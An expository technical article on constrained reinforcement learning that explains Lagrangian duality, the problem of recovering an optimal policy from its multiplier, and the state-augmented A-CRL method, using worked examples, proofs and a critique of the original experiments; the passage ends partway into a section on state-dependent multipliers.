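# State augmentation with the Lagrange multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning

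## Constrained reinforcement learning and the problem of recovering a policy from its multiplier

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In constrained reinforcement learning, other quantities must also reach set thresholds. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network controller that maximises total throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. The usual way to enforce a threshold is to multiply the constrained quantity by a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, add the result to the main reward, and let an ordinary learning algorithm maximise the sum. A simple rule then raises the weight when the agent misses the threshold and lowers it when the agent exceeds the threshold.

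Even with the best possible weights, the agent may have many policies that score equally well, some of which break the constraints. State augmentation with the Lagrange multiplier is one proposed solution. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the current multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts.

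### States, policies and thresholds

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and collects a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for picking actions. A stationary policy depends on the current state alone. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and randomised if it picks by lottery. The long-run average reward of a policy is

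V(π) = the limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) · E[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)]

V(π) is the expected average reward per step over a run of T steps, in the limit as T grows. The expectation E averages over the randomness in the run. If the reward is 1 in some region and 0 elsewhere, V(π) is the expected share of time that the agent spends in that region. Many papers instead use discounted reward, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1.

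A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has several rewards r₀, r₁, …, rₘ, each with its own average V₀, V₁, …, Vₘ. The problem is to

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

where the numbers cᵢ are the thresholds. Write P⋆ for the best value of V₀ that a constraint-satisfying policy can reach, π⋆ for a policy that reaches it, and Π⋆ for the set of all such policies. The constraints here are constraints on expectations. A policy that overshoots badly on half its runs and falls short on the other half can still pass, which will matter later.

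### The multiplier and the dual update

The Lagrangian folds the constraints into the objective. It gives each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and scores a policy by

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + λ₁(V₁(π) − c₁) + … + λₘ(Vₘ(π) − cₘ)

The Lagrangian adds λᵢ for each unit of surplus on constraint i and subtracts λᵢ for each unit of shortfall. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP with the single reward r₀ + λ₁(r₁ − c₁) + … + λₘ(rₘ − cₘ), so any standard algorithm can work on it. A Lagrangian-maximising policy, written π(λ), is one that maximises the Lagrangian at λ, and Π(λ) is the set of all such policies. The difficulties discussed below all arise because Π(λ) can contain more than one policy, and possibly very many.

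The dual function records the best score available at each choice of weights:

d(λ) = the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies π

The dual function d(λ) never falls below P⋆. The policy π⋆ meets every threshold, so its surplus terms are zero or positive and it scores at least P⋆ at any λ. The maximum, d(λ), is at least as high. The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ⋆ that minimises d, giving the tightest upper bound, D⋆. This problem has only one variable per constraint, and d is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in λ. Minimising d is therefore easy if one can find π(λ) for any λ that comes up.

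In practice the agent does this by the dual update. It follows π(λ) for a block of T₀ steps, an epoch, and then sets

new λᵢ = max{0, λᵢ − η · (average of rᵢ over the epoch − cᵢ)}

with a small step size η > 0. If the agent collected less of rᵢ than the threshold requires, the bracket is negative and the multiplier rises, so the next policy cares more about constraint i. If it collected more, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, this common-sense rule is also a noisy form of gradient descent on d, since the surplus of a maximising policy on constraint i is a slope of d in the direction of λᵢ.

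### Equal values

Solving the dual problem would be of little use if D⋆ were far above P⋆. Most non-convex problems have such a gap, and a CMDP is non-convex because the averages Vᵢ are not concave functions of the policy. Yet Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs, P⋆ = D⋆, if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (Slater's condition).

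The proof optimizes over occupation measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupation measure is the fraction of (discounted) time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Rewards are linear in the occupation measure, but generally not in the action probabilities. The average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of some third policy, whose rewards are the average of theirs, so the set of occupation measures is convex. The CMDP is therefore a linear program in the occupation measure, and its optimal value is a concave function of the thresholds. A standard result of convex analysis then shows that the duality gap is zero.

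Slater's condition also keeps the best multiplier, λ⋆, finite. For a discounted problem with one constraint and rewards between 0 and 1, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that λ⋆ is at most 2/(ξ(1 − γ)) if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of ξ. A smaller margin may therefore require a larger multiplier.

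The 2019 theorem covers discounted rewards and policies of any form. For a neural network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Calvo-Fullana and colleagues apply the theorem to long-run averages, which its proof does not cover, but there are separate proofs for the average-reward case. Kurano, Nakagami and Huang give a saddle-point theorem for compact state and action spaces. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves, without Slater's condition, that the duality gap is zero for finite models in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states it is certain to leave permanently.

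The equality P⋆ = D⋆ can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent must prepare for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which vanishes when the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a point. According to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), the equality fails because the underlying convexity is lost, and Slater's condition is then no longer enough. None of the problems below has this kind of uncertainty, so it is safe to assume P⋆ = D⋆ for them.

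### From equal values to policies

Solving a CMDP can take more than finding λ⋆ and solving the weighted MDP it defines, because the resulting policy may not solve the original problem. The 2019 paper can give the opposite impression. Its abstract claims convergence "to the optimal solution", and in its test, a gridworld with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the agent did learn to cross by the safe one. But its convergence theorem bounds the dual function after enough updates, which shows that a value converges, not that the policy does. The paper on state augmentation, written two years later by the same four people, has a central example in which knowing the optimal value is not enough to determine the policy.

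A short chain of inequalities makes the logic plain. Since π⋆ meets the constraints,

P⋆ ≤ L(π⋆, λ⋆) ≤ d(λ⋆) = D⋆ = P⋆

The two ends of the chain are equal, so all the terms in between are equal too. Hence π⋆ maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆, and Π⋆ is a subset of Π(λ⋆). The reverse inclusion need not hold. To be optimal, a member of Π(λ⋆) must also meet every threshold and have no surplus on any constraint whose multiplier is positive, and maximising the weighted reward enforces neither condition. If Π(λ⋆) contains a single policy, that policy is the optimum. Otherwise, λ⋆ does not determine which member to choose. Obtaining an optimal, constraint-satisfying policy from the solution of the multiplier problem is called primal recovery.

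### The monitoring example

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that must monitor two regions. The agent moves between three states, R0, R1 and R2. It must go from R0 to R1 or R2, and from either of these it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. V₀, V₁ and V₂ are the shares of time it spends in R0, R1 and R2, so c₁ = c₂ = 1/3.

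The constraints require the agent to spend at least two thirds of its time in R1 and R2 combined, so it can spend at most one third in R0. A policy that chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step attains this bound, since in the long run it spends exactly a third of its time in each state. Therefore P⋆ = 1/3. Slater's condition also holds, because another policy can spend 40% of its time in each of R1 and R2.

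We can try to find that policy through the multipliers. Apart from a constant, the combined reward is 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. The agent can stay in R1 or R2 forever, but it can occupy R0 at most every other step. If m is the larger multiplier, staying in the corresponding region earns m per step, while alternating between that region and R0 earns an average of (1 + m)/2. Alternating is therefore better when m is below 1, and staying is better when m is above 1.

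| Multipliers | Policies that maximise the combined reward | Long-run time in R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | return to R0 at every chance, leave it for either region | 1/2, with the other half split in any way |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | anything that avoids R2 in the long run | up to 1/2, the rest, 0 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | stay in R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
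| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | settle in R1 or R2 and stay there | 0, with all the time in one region |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | every policy | anything the agent can achieve |

Swapping the labels covers the cases where λ₂ is larger. The coin-tossing policy is not a maximiser in any row above the last.

The dual function follows from the same comparison:

d(λ) = max{m, (1 + m)/2} − (λ₁ + λ₂)/3

When both multipliers are zero, d is 1/2, the best the agent could do for R0 without constraints. For a given m, raising the smaller multiplier up to m only lowers d, so the minimum lies where the two are equal. There, d falls as 1/2 − m/6 until m reaches 1, then rises as m/3. The unique optimal multiplier is therefore λ⋆ = (1, 1), and D⋆ = 1/3 = P⋆, as the theorem requires.

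And at (1, 1) every policy is a maximiser. All three states pay the same, so for any policy at all

L(π, (1, 1)) = V₀ + V₁ + V₂ − 2/3 = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

At λ⋆ = (1, 1), the Lagrangian is 1/3 for an agent that stays in R1 forever, for one that never goes near R1, and for the optimal policy. Π(λ⋆) contains every policy, so looking for an optimal one within it is the same as solving the original problem. Approaching (1, 1) from either side doesn't help either. The agent spends half its time in R0 just below (1, 1) and none just above it, and no nearby multiplier makes it spend a third of the time there, as the solution requires. This jump appears as a kink in d, where the slope along the line λ₁ = λ₂ changes from −1/6 to 1/3. Lu and colleagues trace such kinks to the same cause, a Lagrangian with more than one maximiser.

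The shape of the attainable set shows why no other choice of weights would work better. The attainable triples of time shares (V₀, V₁, V₂) fill a quadrilateral with corners (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), each of which belongs to a deterministic policy. The combined reward is linear on this quadrilateral, so unless it is constant, it reaches its maximum only at a corner or along an edge. The triple (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) lies strictly inside, so it is a maximiser only when the weights are equal, in which case every attainable triple is a maximiser. Any two positive thresholds whose sum is strictly between 1/2 and 1 also put the optimum in the interior and give the same λ⋆.

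Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show in their formal remark that for some CMDPs there is no λ at which Π(λ) and Π⋆ are the same set. This is the sense in which no weighting of the rewards induces the optimum. The optimum can still maximise a weighted reward, as it does at (1, 1). Their introduction therefore goes a bit too far in saying that no weights enable the agent to learn a policy that satisfies the requirements. A learner at (1, 1) might find the right policy by chance. And when the multipliers are equal and above 1, an agent that tosses a coin once in R0 to decide where to stay permanently meets both thresholds in expectation, though its long-run share of time in R0 is zero.

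The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays. Always playing rock is therefore as good a reply as any, but Bob could exploit it by switching to paper. Only the even mixture gives Bob no reason to change his strategy. In a CMDP the multiplier corresponds to Bob, and the policy one needs is the maximiser at λ⋆ that would leave λ⋆ unchanged if the multiplier were updated again. A solver given only the weighted reward at λ⋆ cannot distinguish that policy from the other maximisers.

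### Why constrained optima randomise

Ties like these do not require a specially built example. An unconstrained MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, because in each state some action is at least as good as the others and randomising gains nothing. The weighted problem at λ⋆ is an unconstrained MDP, so Π(λ⋆) always contains a deterministic policy. If every optimal stationary policy of the CMDP is randomised, then Π(λ⋆) must contain at least two policies, a randomised one that solves the CMDP and a deterministic one that does not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that such problems are widespread, and the argument is convincing, since CMDPs whose optimum is randomised are common.

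*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a two-state example to show where the randomness comes from. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. In the left-hand state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 on both scales, or move right, for +1 on the main scale and −1 on the constraint scale. In the right-hand state, it collects +1 on both. The expected constraint reward must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. If it always stays, it satisfies the constraint and earns 1/4 on average. If it always moves, the constraint reward averages −1/2, which is too low. If it moves a third of the time, the constraint reward averages exactly 0 and the agent earns 1/2, twice what the safe deterministic policy earns. A deterministic policy can only violate the constraint or leave slack in it. The best multiplier here is 1, at which moving right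 is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying, so the weights again make the agent indifferent in the state where its choice matters.

Deterministic stationary policies fail in the monitoring example because an agent that always leaves R0 for the same region never visits the other, and so misses a constraint completely. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K constraints on long-run averages, an optimal stationary policy needs to randomise in at most K states, provided that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent group of states. The monitoring example doesn't meet this condition, since an agent may settle in either R1 or R2. If the agent goes from R0 to R1 with probability p, the three shares are equal only if it leaves R1 with probability p and R2 with probability 1 − p. It visits both regions only if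 p is strictly between 0 and 1, so it has to randomise in all three states, even though there are only two constraints.

An agent can also strike this balance without randomising. If it repeats the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, it spends exactly a third of its time in each state. It needs memory to do this, because in R0 it must know which region it visited last, and in R1 whether it has just arrived. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that a round-robin policy of this general kind is optimal for problems with a single constraint. For discounted problems, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies whose number of randomisations along any path is limited by the number of constraints, whereas a stationary policy may keep randomising forever.

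Memory has some practical appeal as an alternative to random choices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that random choices are hard to defend where someone has to account for a decision, as with a self-driving car. But without randomness or memory, even deciding whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The same post notes that a CMDP cannot be recast as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. It may still be possible to use an ordinary MDP with more states, such as one whose states include some record of how well the agent has met its constraints so far.

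### Two questions

There are several possible fixes, and they do not all address the same difficulty. One is to put the multiplier into the state and keep updating it. Another is to change the problem slightly, for example by adding a term that breaks ties, so that it yields a single policy. A third is to give the policy a running total of its remaining budget.

The first is primal recovery, which is whether the method ends with an optimal policy that meets the constraints or with something that only behaves like one while it runs. In the monitoring example, recovery means finding the coin-tossing policy, the six-step cycle or an equivalent, when the multiplier problem gives only the numbers (1, 1) and 1/3.

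The other question is whether the agent keeps to its constraints within one episode. The agent that tosses a single coin in R0 and then settles has expected shares of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so it satisfies both constraints of the CMDP, yet in every run it abandons one of the two regions for good. Even the optimal coin-tosser, starting from R0, has about a 9% chance of not having entered R2 after ten moves. This may be harmless for a surveillance robot that has months to even out its visits. But if the limit has to hold in every episode with probability one, an optimal solution of the CMDP may still be unsuitable.

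## The case for putting the multiplier in the state

In the monitoring example, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at the multipliers (1, 1), and a continuing dual update pushes the multipliers back and forth across that point. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this movement instead of suppressing it. Their method, augmented constrained reinforcement learning (A-CRL), keeps the dual update running while the agent acts, so the agent switches between several policies, none of them optimal, in proportions that satisfy the constraints. To make this possible, they train a multiplier-augmented policy, which takes both the environment's state and the current multipliers as inputs.

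### Training and execution

In the training phase, the learner samples pairs (s, λ) of an environment state and a multiplier from a chosen range. It then maximises the long-run average of the combined reward with λ held fixed. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, because a fixed multiplier can be treated as another part of the state. This produces a single network π(s, λ) that should behave like a Lagrangian-maximising policy π(λ) for every λ in the range. Whether it does depends on how flexible the network is and how well it was trained.

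Since λ is fixed during training, the policy does not anticipate updates to it. Given the multipliers (0.9, 0.8), a trained agent in the monitoring example alternates between R0 and R1 as if those weights would last forever. The theory requires this apparent short-sightedness, because the proof assumes that the agent follows a maximiser for the current multiplier, not for a forecast of later ones.

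During the execution phase, the network's weights are fixed. The multipliers start at zero. The agent acts for an epoch of T₀ steps with the policy π(s, λ), and the dual update then raises or lowers each multiplier according to the constrained rewards the agent collected. This cycle repeats for as long as the agent operates. The update is the same as in the usual Lagrangian method, but here it selects among behaviours the network has already learned instead of guiding learning. It takes very little computation, since it needs only the constrained rewards from the latest epoch and one subtraction per constraint.

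The thresholds matter only during execution. With λ fixed, the terms −λᵢcᵢ in the combined reward don't depend on the policy, so π(λ) is the same whatever the thresholds are. An operator could raise the target for R1 from 1/3 to 0.4 and keep the same network, provided that training covered the multipliers the new target requires.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues has three assumptions. Some policy must satisfy every constraint with a margin C > 0, which is Slater's condition. The surpluses rᵢ − cᵢ must be bounded by a number B. And the average of rᵢ over an epoch must be an unbiased estimate of Vᵢ(π(λ)), the long-run average of the policy that the agent follows in that epoch. If the agent follows a Lagrangian-maximising policy in every epoch, then for each constraint

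the limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) · [rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + … + rᵢ(s_T, a_T)] ≥ cᵢ with probability one

and the expected long-run average of r₀ is at least P⋆ − ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the dual update.

This guarantee applies to time averages along the agent's trajectory, not to any single policy it uses. If the update stops at some epoch, the policy in use at that moment need not be near-optimal. When Π(λ) contains many policies, the theorem holds whichever of them the agent follows, even one that would perform badly if the agent kept using it.

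The guarantee is stronger than the CMDP's constraints in one respect. The agent that tosses one coin and then settles in R1 or R2 for good satisfies those constraints but not the theorem, which requires the time averages to reach their thresholds in almost every run. This requirement applies only in the limit, so an agent may fall short for any finite number of steps and still satisfy the theorem.

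The assumption of unbiased estimates is the hardest to meet in practice. When an agent in R2 switches to a policy that stays in R1, it needs two moves to get there, so its first steps do not reflect the policy's long-run behaviour. In an appendix, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead assume that a long enough epoch makes the bias as small as desired, and that the dual function rises steeply enough away from λ⋆ that a small bias cannot reverse the multiplier's drift towards it. The constraints then hold as before, and the loss of reward grows by a term β that measures the remaining bias.

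They also acknowledge that Ding and co-authors had an analogous theorem for discounted problems in 2020. Their newer contribution is the conclusion that, if the guarantee holds only while the dual update is running, the agent should learn the whole family of policies π(λ) and keep running the update after deployment.

### Why the constraints hold

Write gᵢ for the average surplus on constraint i in an epoch, so that the dual update is "new λᵢ = max{0, λᵢ − ηgᵢ}". Cutting the multiplier off at zero can only make it larger, so the new λᵢ is at least λᵢ − ηgᵢ. Applying this K times, starting from zero, gives

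cᵢ − (average of rᵢ over K epochs) ≤ λᵢ / (ηK)

where λᵢ is the multiplier after the K epochs. This inequality holds on every run and for any policy, good or bad. If the agent's average stayed below the threshold by some fixed amount, the multiplier would have to grow in proportion to K. As long as the multipliers stay bounded, any shortfall shrinks to nothing.

What remains is to show that the multipliers do not run away, and here the quality of the policy matters. The policy with margin C earns at least V₀ + C(λ₁ + … + λₘ) in the Lagrangian, where V₀ is its own main reward. The dual function d therefore rises at least linearly as the multipliers grow, and d(λ) can be close to P⋆ only in a bounded region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then expand the squared distance from the multipliers to λ⋆ after one update and find that

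expected new squared distance ≤ old squared distance − 2η(d(λ) − D⋆) + η²B²

The expected distance shrinks wherever d(λ) exceeds D⋆ by more than ηB²/2, so large multipliers tend to decrease. In the monitoring example with η = 0.5, we can use the policy that spends 40% of its time in each of R1 and R2 to show that the expected distance shrinks whenever λ₁ + λ₂ is above about 4.1.

The printed proof uses this to show that, at any single epoch, the multipliers are bounded with high probability. The claim requires slightly more, since a run could in principle contain increasingly rare excursions of growing size. The gap can be closed because each update has a bounded length and the pull toward λ⋆ doesn't fade far from it. Together, these make it exponentially unlikely that a multiplier has grown in proportion to k by epoch k.

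### Why the reward is near-optimal

The bound on the reward follows from a second expansion, of the squared length of the multiplier vector itself:

|new λ|² ≤ |λ|² − 2η(λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ) + η²|g|²

We sum this over K epochs, starting from λ = 0. The left-hand side cannot be negative, so if |g| never exceeds B, the average of λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ is at most ηB²/2. The agent therefore cannot collect much combined reward from its constraint terms on average, because any surplus in a constraint lowers the multiplier that weights it.

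In each epoch the agent follows a maximiser, so its expected main reward plus its expected constraint terms equals d(λ), which is never below P⋆. The constraint terms average at most ηB²/2, so the main reward averages at least P⋆ − ηB²/2. This bound holds in expectation after any number of epochs. It is easy to meet early on, when the multipliers are still near zero and the agent pursues the main reward while neglecting its constraints.

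A smaller step size η reduces the possible loss of reward, but it raises the bound on the shortfall, λᵢ/(ηK), at any given K, so the agent may take longer to satisfy its constraints.

### What B has to bound

As printed, the theorem asks for |rᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ B for each constraint separately, but the proof uses B as a bound on |g|, the length of the whole vector of surpluses. With m constraints, a bound of B on each component only gives |g|² ≤ mB². A small example shows that the difference is real. Suppose that there is one state and three actions:

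| Action | Main reward | Surplus on each constraint |
|---|---|---|
| hold | 0 | 0 |
| spend | 0.1 | −1 |
| save | −1.9 | +1 |

Suppose there are two identical constraints, each requiring an average surplus of at least 0, and η = 1. The agent does best by holding forever, so P⋆ = 0. When both multipliers are 0, spending has the highest combined reward, 0.1, and after one epoch of spending both multipliers rise to 1. Saving then has the highest combined reward, −1.9 + 2 = 0.1, and after one epoch of saving both multipliers return to 0. The agent keeps alternating between spending and saving, and its average reward is −0.9.

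Each surplus is at most 1 in size, so the theorem as printed gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the average, which is false. The squared length of the surplus vector is 2, which gives the correct bound of −1. B must therefore bound the length of the whole vector. If B bounds only each component, mB² must replace B². The method still works with this correction because the loss vanishes as η shrinks, but at a fixed step size the worst-case loss can grow with the number of constraints.

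The loss in this example comes from the large step size. Holding is the best action whenever the two multipliers sum to between 0.1 and 1.9, and a step of 1 jumps over that whole range. With a step of 0.2, both multipliers would rise to 0.2 after the first epoch and the agent would hold from then on.

### The switching cycle in the monitoring example

The only optimal multiplier in the monitoring example is (1, 1), rather than a range, so the agent has to keep switching. We set η = 0.5, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, and ignore the occasional step the agent spends moving between regions when its policy changes.

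When both multipliers are below 1, the agent alternates between R0 and the region with the larger multiplier. It spends half the epoch in that region, which is 1/6 more than the threshold, so the region's multiplier falls by 0.5 × 1/6 = 1/12. It never visits the other region, whose multiplier rises by 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6, so λ₁ + λ₂ rises by 1/12.

When the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that multiplier's region for the whole epoch. That multiplier falls by 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the other again rises by 1/6, so their sum falls by 1/6.

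Since the multipliers stay bounded, their rises and falls must balance in the long run. One "stay" epoch offsets two alternating epochs, so one epoch in three is a "stay" epoch. The agent spends half of each alternating epoch in R0, so it spends 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of its time there, which is the optimum.

Starting from zero, the multipliers settle after 19 epochs into a cycle of six, which they enter at the third row below (if a multiplier equals exactly 1, both kinds of behaviour are maximisers, and the agent here alternates):

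| λ₁, λ₂ | What the agent does | Time in R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11/12, 13/12 | stays in R2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 13/12, 9/12 | stays in R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 9/12, 11/12 | alternates between R0 and R2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 11/12, 10/12 | alternates between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 10/12, 1 | alternates between R0 and R2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 1, 11/12 | alternates between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Each column of times adds up to 2, a third of the six epochs. But in every row the policy never visits at least one of R1 and R2, so stopping the update at any point would leave the agent with a policy that completely misses at least one threshold. The four kinds of behaviour in the table are the four corners of the quadrilateral of attainable time shares. No fixed multiplier singles out the point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) inside it, but as the multiplier changes, the agent moves among the corners in proportions that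 average to that point.

The agent achieves an average reward of 1/3 here, well above the theorem's guarantee. The squared length of the surplus vector is at most 5/9, so with η = 0.5 the guaranteed average is 1/3 − 5/36, or about 0.19. Once the multipliers stay above zero, the accumulated surplus on each constraint stays bounded above and below, so the shares of time spent in R1 and R2 each converge to exactly 1/3, leaving the rest for R0.

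The paper's abstract describes an algorithm that "provably samples actions from the optimal policy", a phrase Calvo-Fullana and colleagues kept when they revised the abstract in 2023. This is true only of long-run frequencies. Over the six epochs, the agent leaves R0 for each region equally often, and in R1 and R2 it stays as often as it returns, just like the optimal agent that tosses a fair coin at every step. But the order of actions is quite different. With epochs of ten steps, the A-CRL agent spends ten steps at a time in R1, which the coin-tossing agent does less than once in five hundred arrivals. If long absences from a region do harm, the two agents are not interchangeable, and a CMDP with only long-run averages cannot express that difference.

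### The multiplier as a memory

An agent can solve the monitoring problem without random choices if it has some memory of where it has been. The multipliers provide this memory. If they start at zero and the cut-off at zero never applies, then after K epochs

λᵢ = ηK · (cᵢ − average of rᵢ so far)

so each multiplier is the accumulated shortfall on its constraint, scaled by the step size. At the top of the six-epoch cycle, λ₂ = 13/12 means that the agent is 13/6 epochs behind on R2. With ten steps to an epoch, it has spent about 22 fewer steps there than the threshold called for. The agent responds by staying in R2 until it has made up enough of the deficit.

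The cut-off at zero makes the memory one-sided. In the first epoch, an agent that alternates between R0 and R1 builds up a surplus on R1, but λ₁ is already zero and cannot fall, so the surplus is not recorded. An agent can make up a shortfall later, but any surplus it builds up while a multiplier is at zero does not count towards later epochs. This is a sensible precaution for a long-running agent, which might otherwise stay away from a region for months because of many earlier visits.

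A more recent method keeps the accumulated total itself in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) computes a penalty from that total and, at each step, adds the decrease in the penalty to the main reward. The penalty is a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, so the added reward stays bounded however large the total becomes. For a small change in the total, the decrease in the penalty is roughly the change times the slope of the penalty, and on the quadratic part the slope is proportional to the accumulated shortfall. The slope therefore acts like the multiplier in A-CRL. The main difference is that the agent maximises a reward that depends on how the total changes, whereas an A-CRL agent learns with the multiplier held fixed.

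If the multiplier is only a rescaled record of the past, the Lagrangian may be unnecessary. *SAUTE RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection in arguing for its own method, which gives the policy its remaining budget. It adds that it is unclear whether a policy trained with the Lagrangian construction would satisfy the constraints almost surely.

For long-run averages, their first point seems too strong. From a record of the shortfall, an agent can see how far behind it is, but not how much main reward to give up to catch up. The multiplier provides both, since it is also the weight in the combined reward, and it turns each training problem into an ordinary MDP. Their other point is fair. It concerns tasks such as landing a plane, where the limit must hold every time and later good landings cannot offset a bad one. The A-CRL theorem's "with probability one" guarantee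 applies to averages over an endless run, so it does not ensure that each landing meets the limit. The theorem also assumes exact maximisers, which a trained network only approximates.

### The original experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran A-CRL on the three-state monitoring problem for 1,000 epochs of ten steps with η = 0.5, and plotted the last 20 epochs. In R1, the probability of staying switches between 0 and 1, with no values in between. It switches at epoch 989, for example, when λ₁ rises above 1. The share of time in R1 averages 1/3 over the whole run, though it is not 1/3 in any plotted epoch. The calculation above predicts this behaviour, so the experiment confirms the mechanism more than it tests the method.

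Calvo-Fullana and colleagues then compared it with an ordinary primal-dual learner, which has no stored family of policies. After each epoch, this learner takes one gradient step to improve its policy for the current multiplier and one step to update the multiplier. Its policy also swings between extremes and meets the constraints only on average, so it would have to keep learning after deployment. They point out that the necessary gradients are hard to estimate online. The usual remedy is an actor-critic method, which learns a value function alongside the policy, but this works best when the policy settles down, and here the policy keeps changing.

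The primal-dual learner is also slow to react. In a run of 400,000 epochs, λ₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about epoch 390,000. For those 8,000 epochs, or 80,000 steps, the agent was relearning how to stay in R1 while λ₁ kept growing. An A-CRL agent has already learned both behaviours and can switch at the next epoch.

The size of this contrast partly reflects the settings. The primal-dual run used a dual step of 0.0025, 200 times smaller than the A-CRL step. By the memory formula, a multiplier of 1 represents two epochs of shortfall in the A-CRL run and 400 in the primal-dual run, before any delay from relearning. The smaller step is not arbitrary, since a learner that must relearn as its multiplier changes could hardly use a step of 0.5, but the plots do not separate the effect of the step from the delay caused by relearning. The 1,000 epochs also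 exclude the training A-CRL needed beforehand.

In the larger experiment, an agent moves in a square of side 10 and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. The policy draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps over the inputs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained it without dual updates, using a million iterations of policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that increases the reward, on rollouts of 20 steps. When they set the first multiplier to 5 and the others to 0, the trained agent headed for the first region from any position. When two multipliers were high, it headed for either of the corresponding regions.

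During execution, the multipliers were updated after every step with η = 0.01. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps each met all four targets, and the average shares were well above the targets. The agent spent hardly any time outside the four regions, and harder targets had higher multipliers on average.

This is good evidence that one network can learn a usable family of policies and that the dual update can steer it. But the experiment doesn't test optimality, because the main reward was zero everywhere, which makes every policy that meets the targets optimal. The targets also add up to only 50%, which leaves a lot of room for error. A harder test would include a main reward that pulled the agent away from the regions, as R0 does in the small example.

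Calvo-Fullana and colleagues attribute the success of all 100 runs to their theorem, but neither version of it covers this experiment, because a one-step epoch is short and gives a biased sample of a policy's long-run behaviour. The small step size probably makes up for this, since a multiplier that moves by at most 0.01 at a time leaves the policy almost unchanged for many steps. The inequality for the shortfall holds without such assumptions. After 200,000 steps with η = 0.01, even a multiplier of 5 would mean a shortfall of at most 0.25 percentage points. The practical check for an imperfect network is therefore whether the multipliers level off.

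Later work extends the method to teams. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) uses the oscillation of the multipliers to make several agents alternate between monitoring tasks. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) considers agents that move independently but share limits on common resources. Each agent repeatedly brings its multipliers closer to those of its neighbours. In the paper's experiments, agents that learned separately failed to meet the shared constraints because none of them could tell how much to contribute, which a common multiplier tells them in a few numbers.

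### Multipliers that depend on the state

A-CRL is easy to confuse with another line of work, in which a neural network takes the environment's state as input and outputs a multiplier λ(s). An early example, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), trains such a network alongside the policy with alternating gradient steps, and starts training the network only when the expected cost gets close to its threshold.

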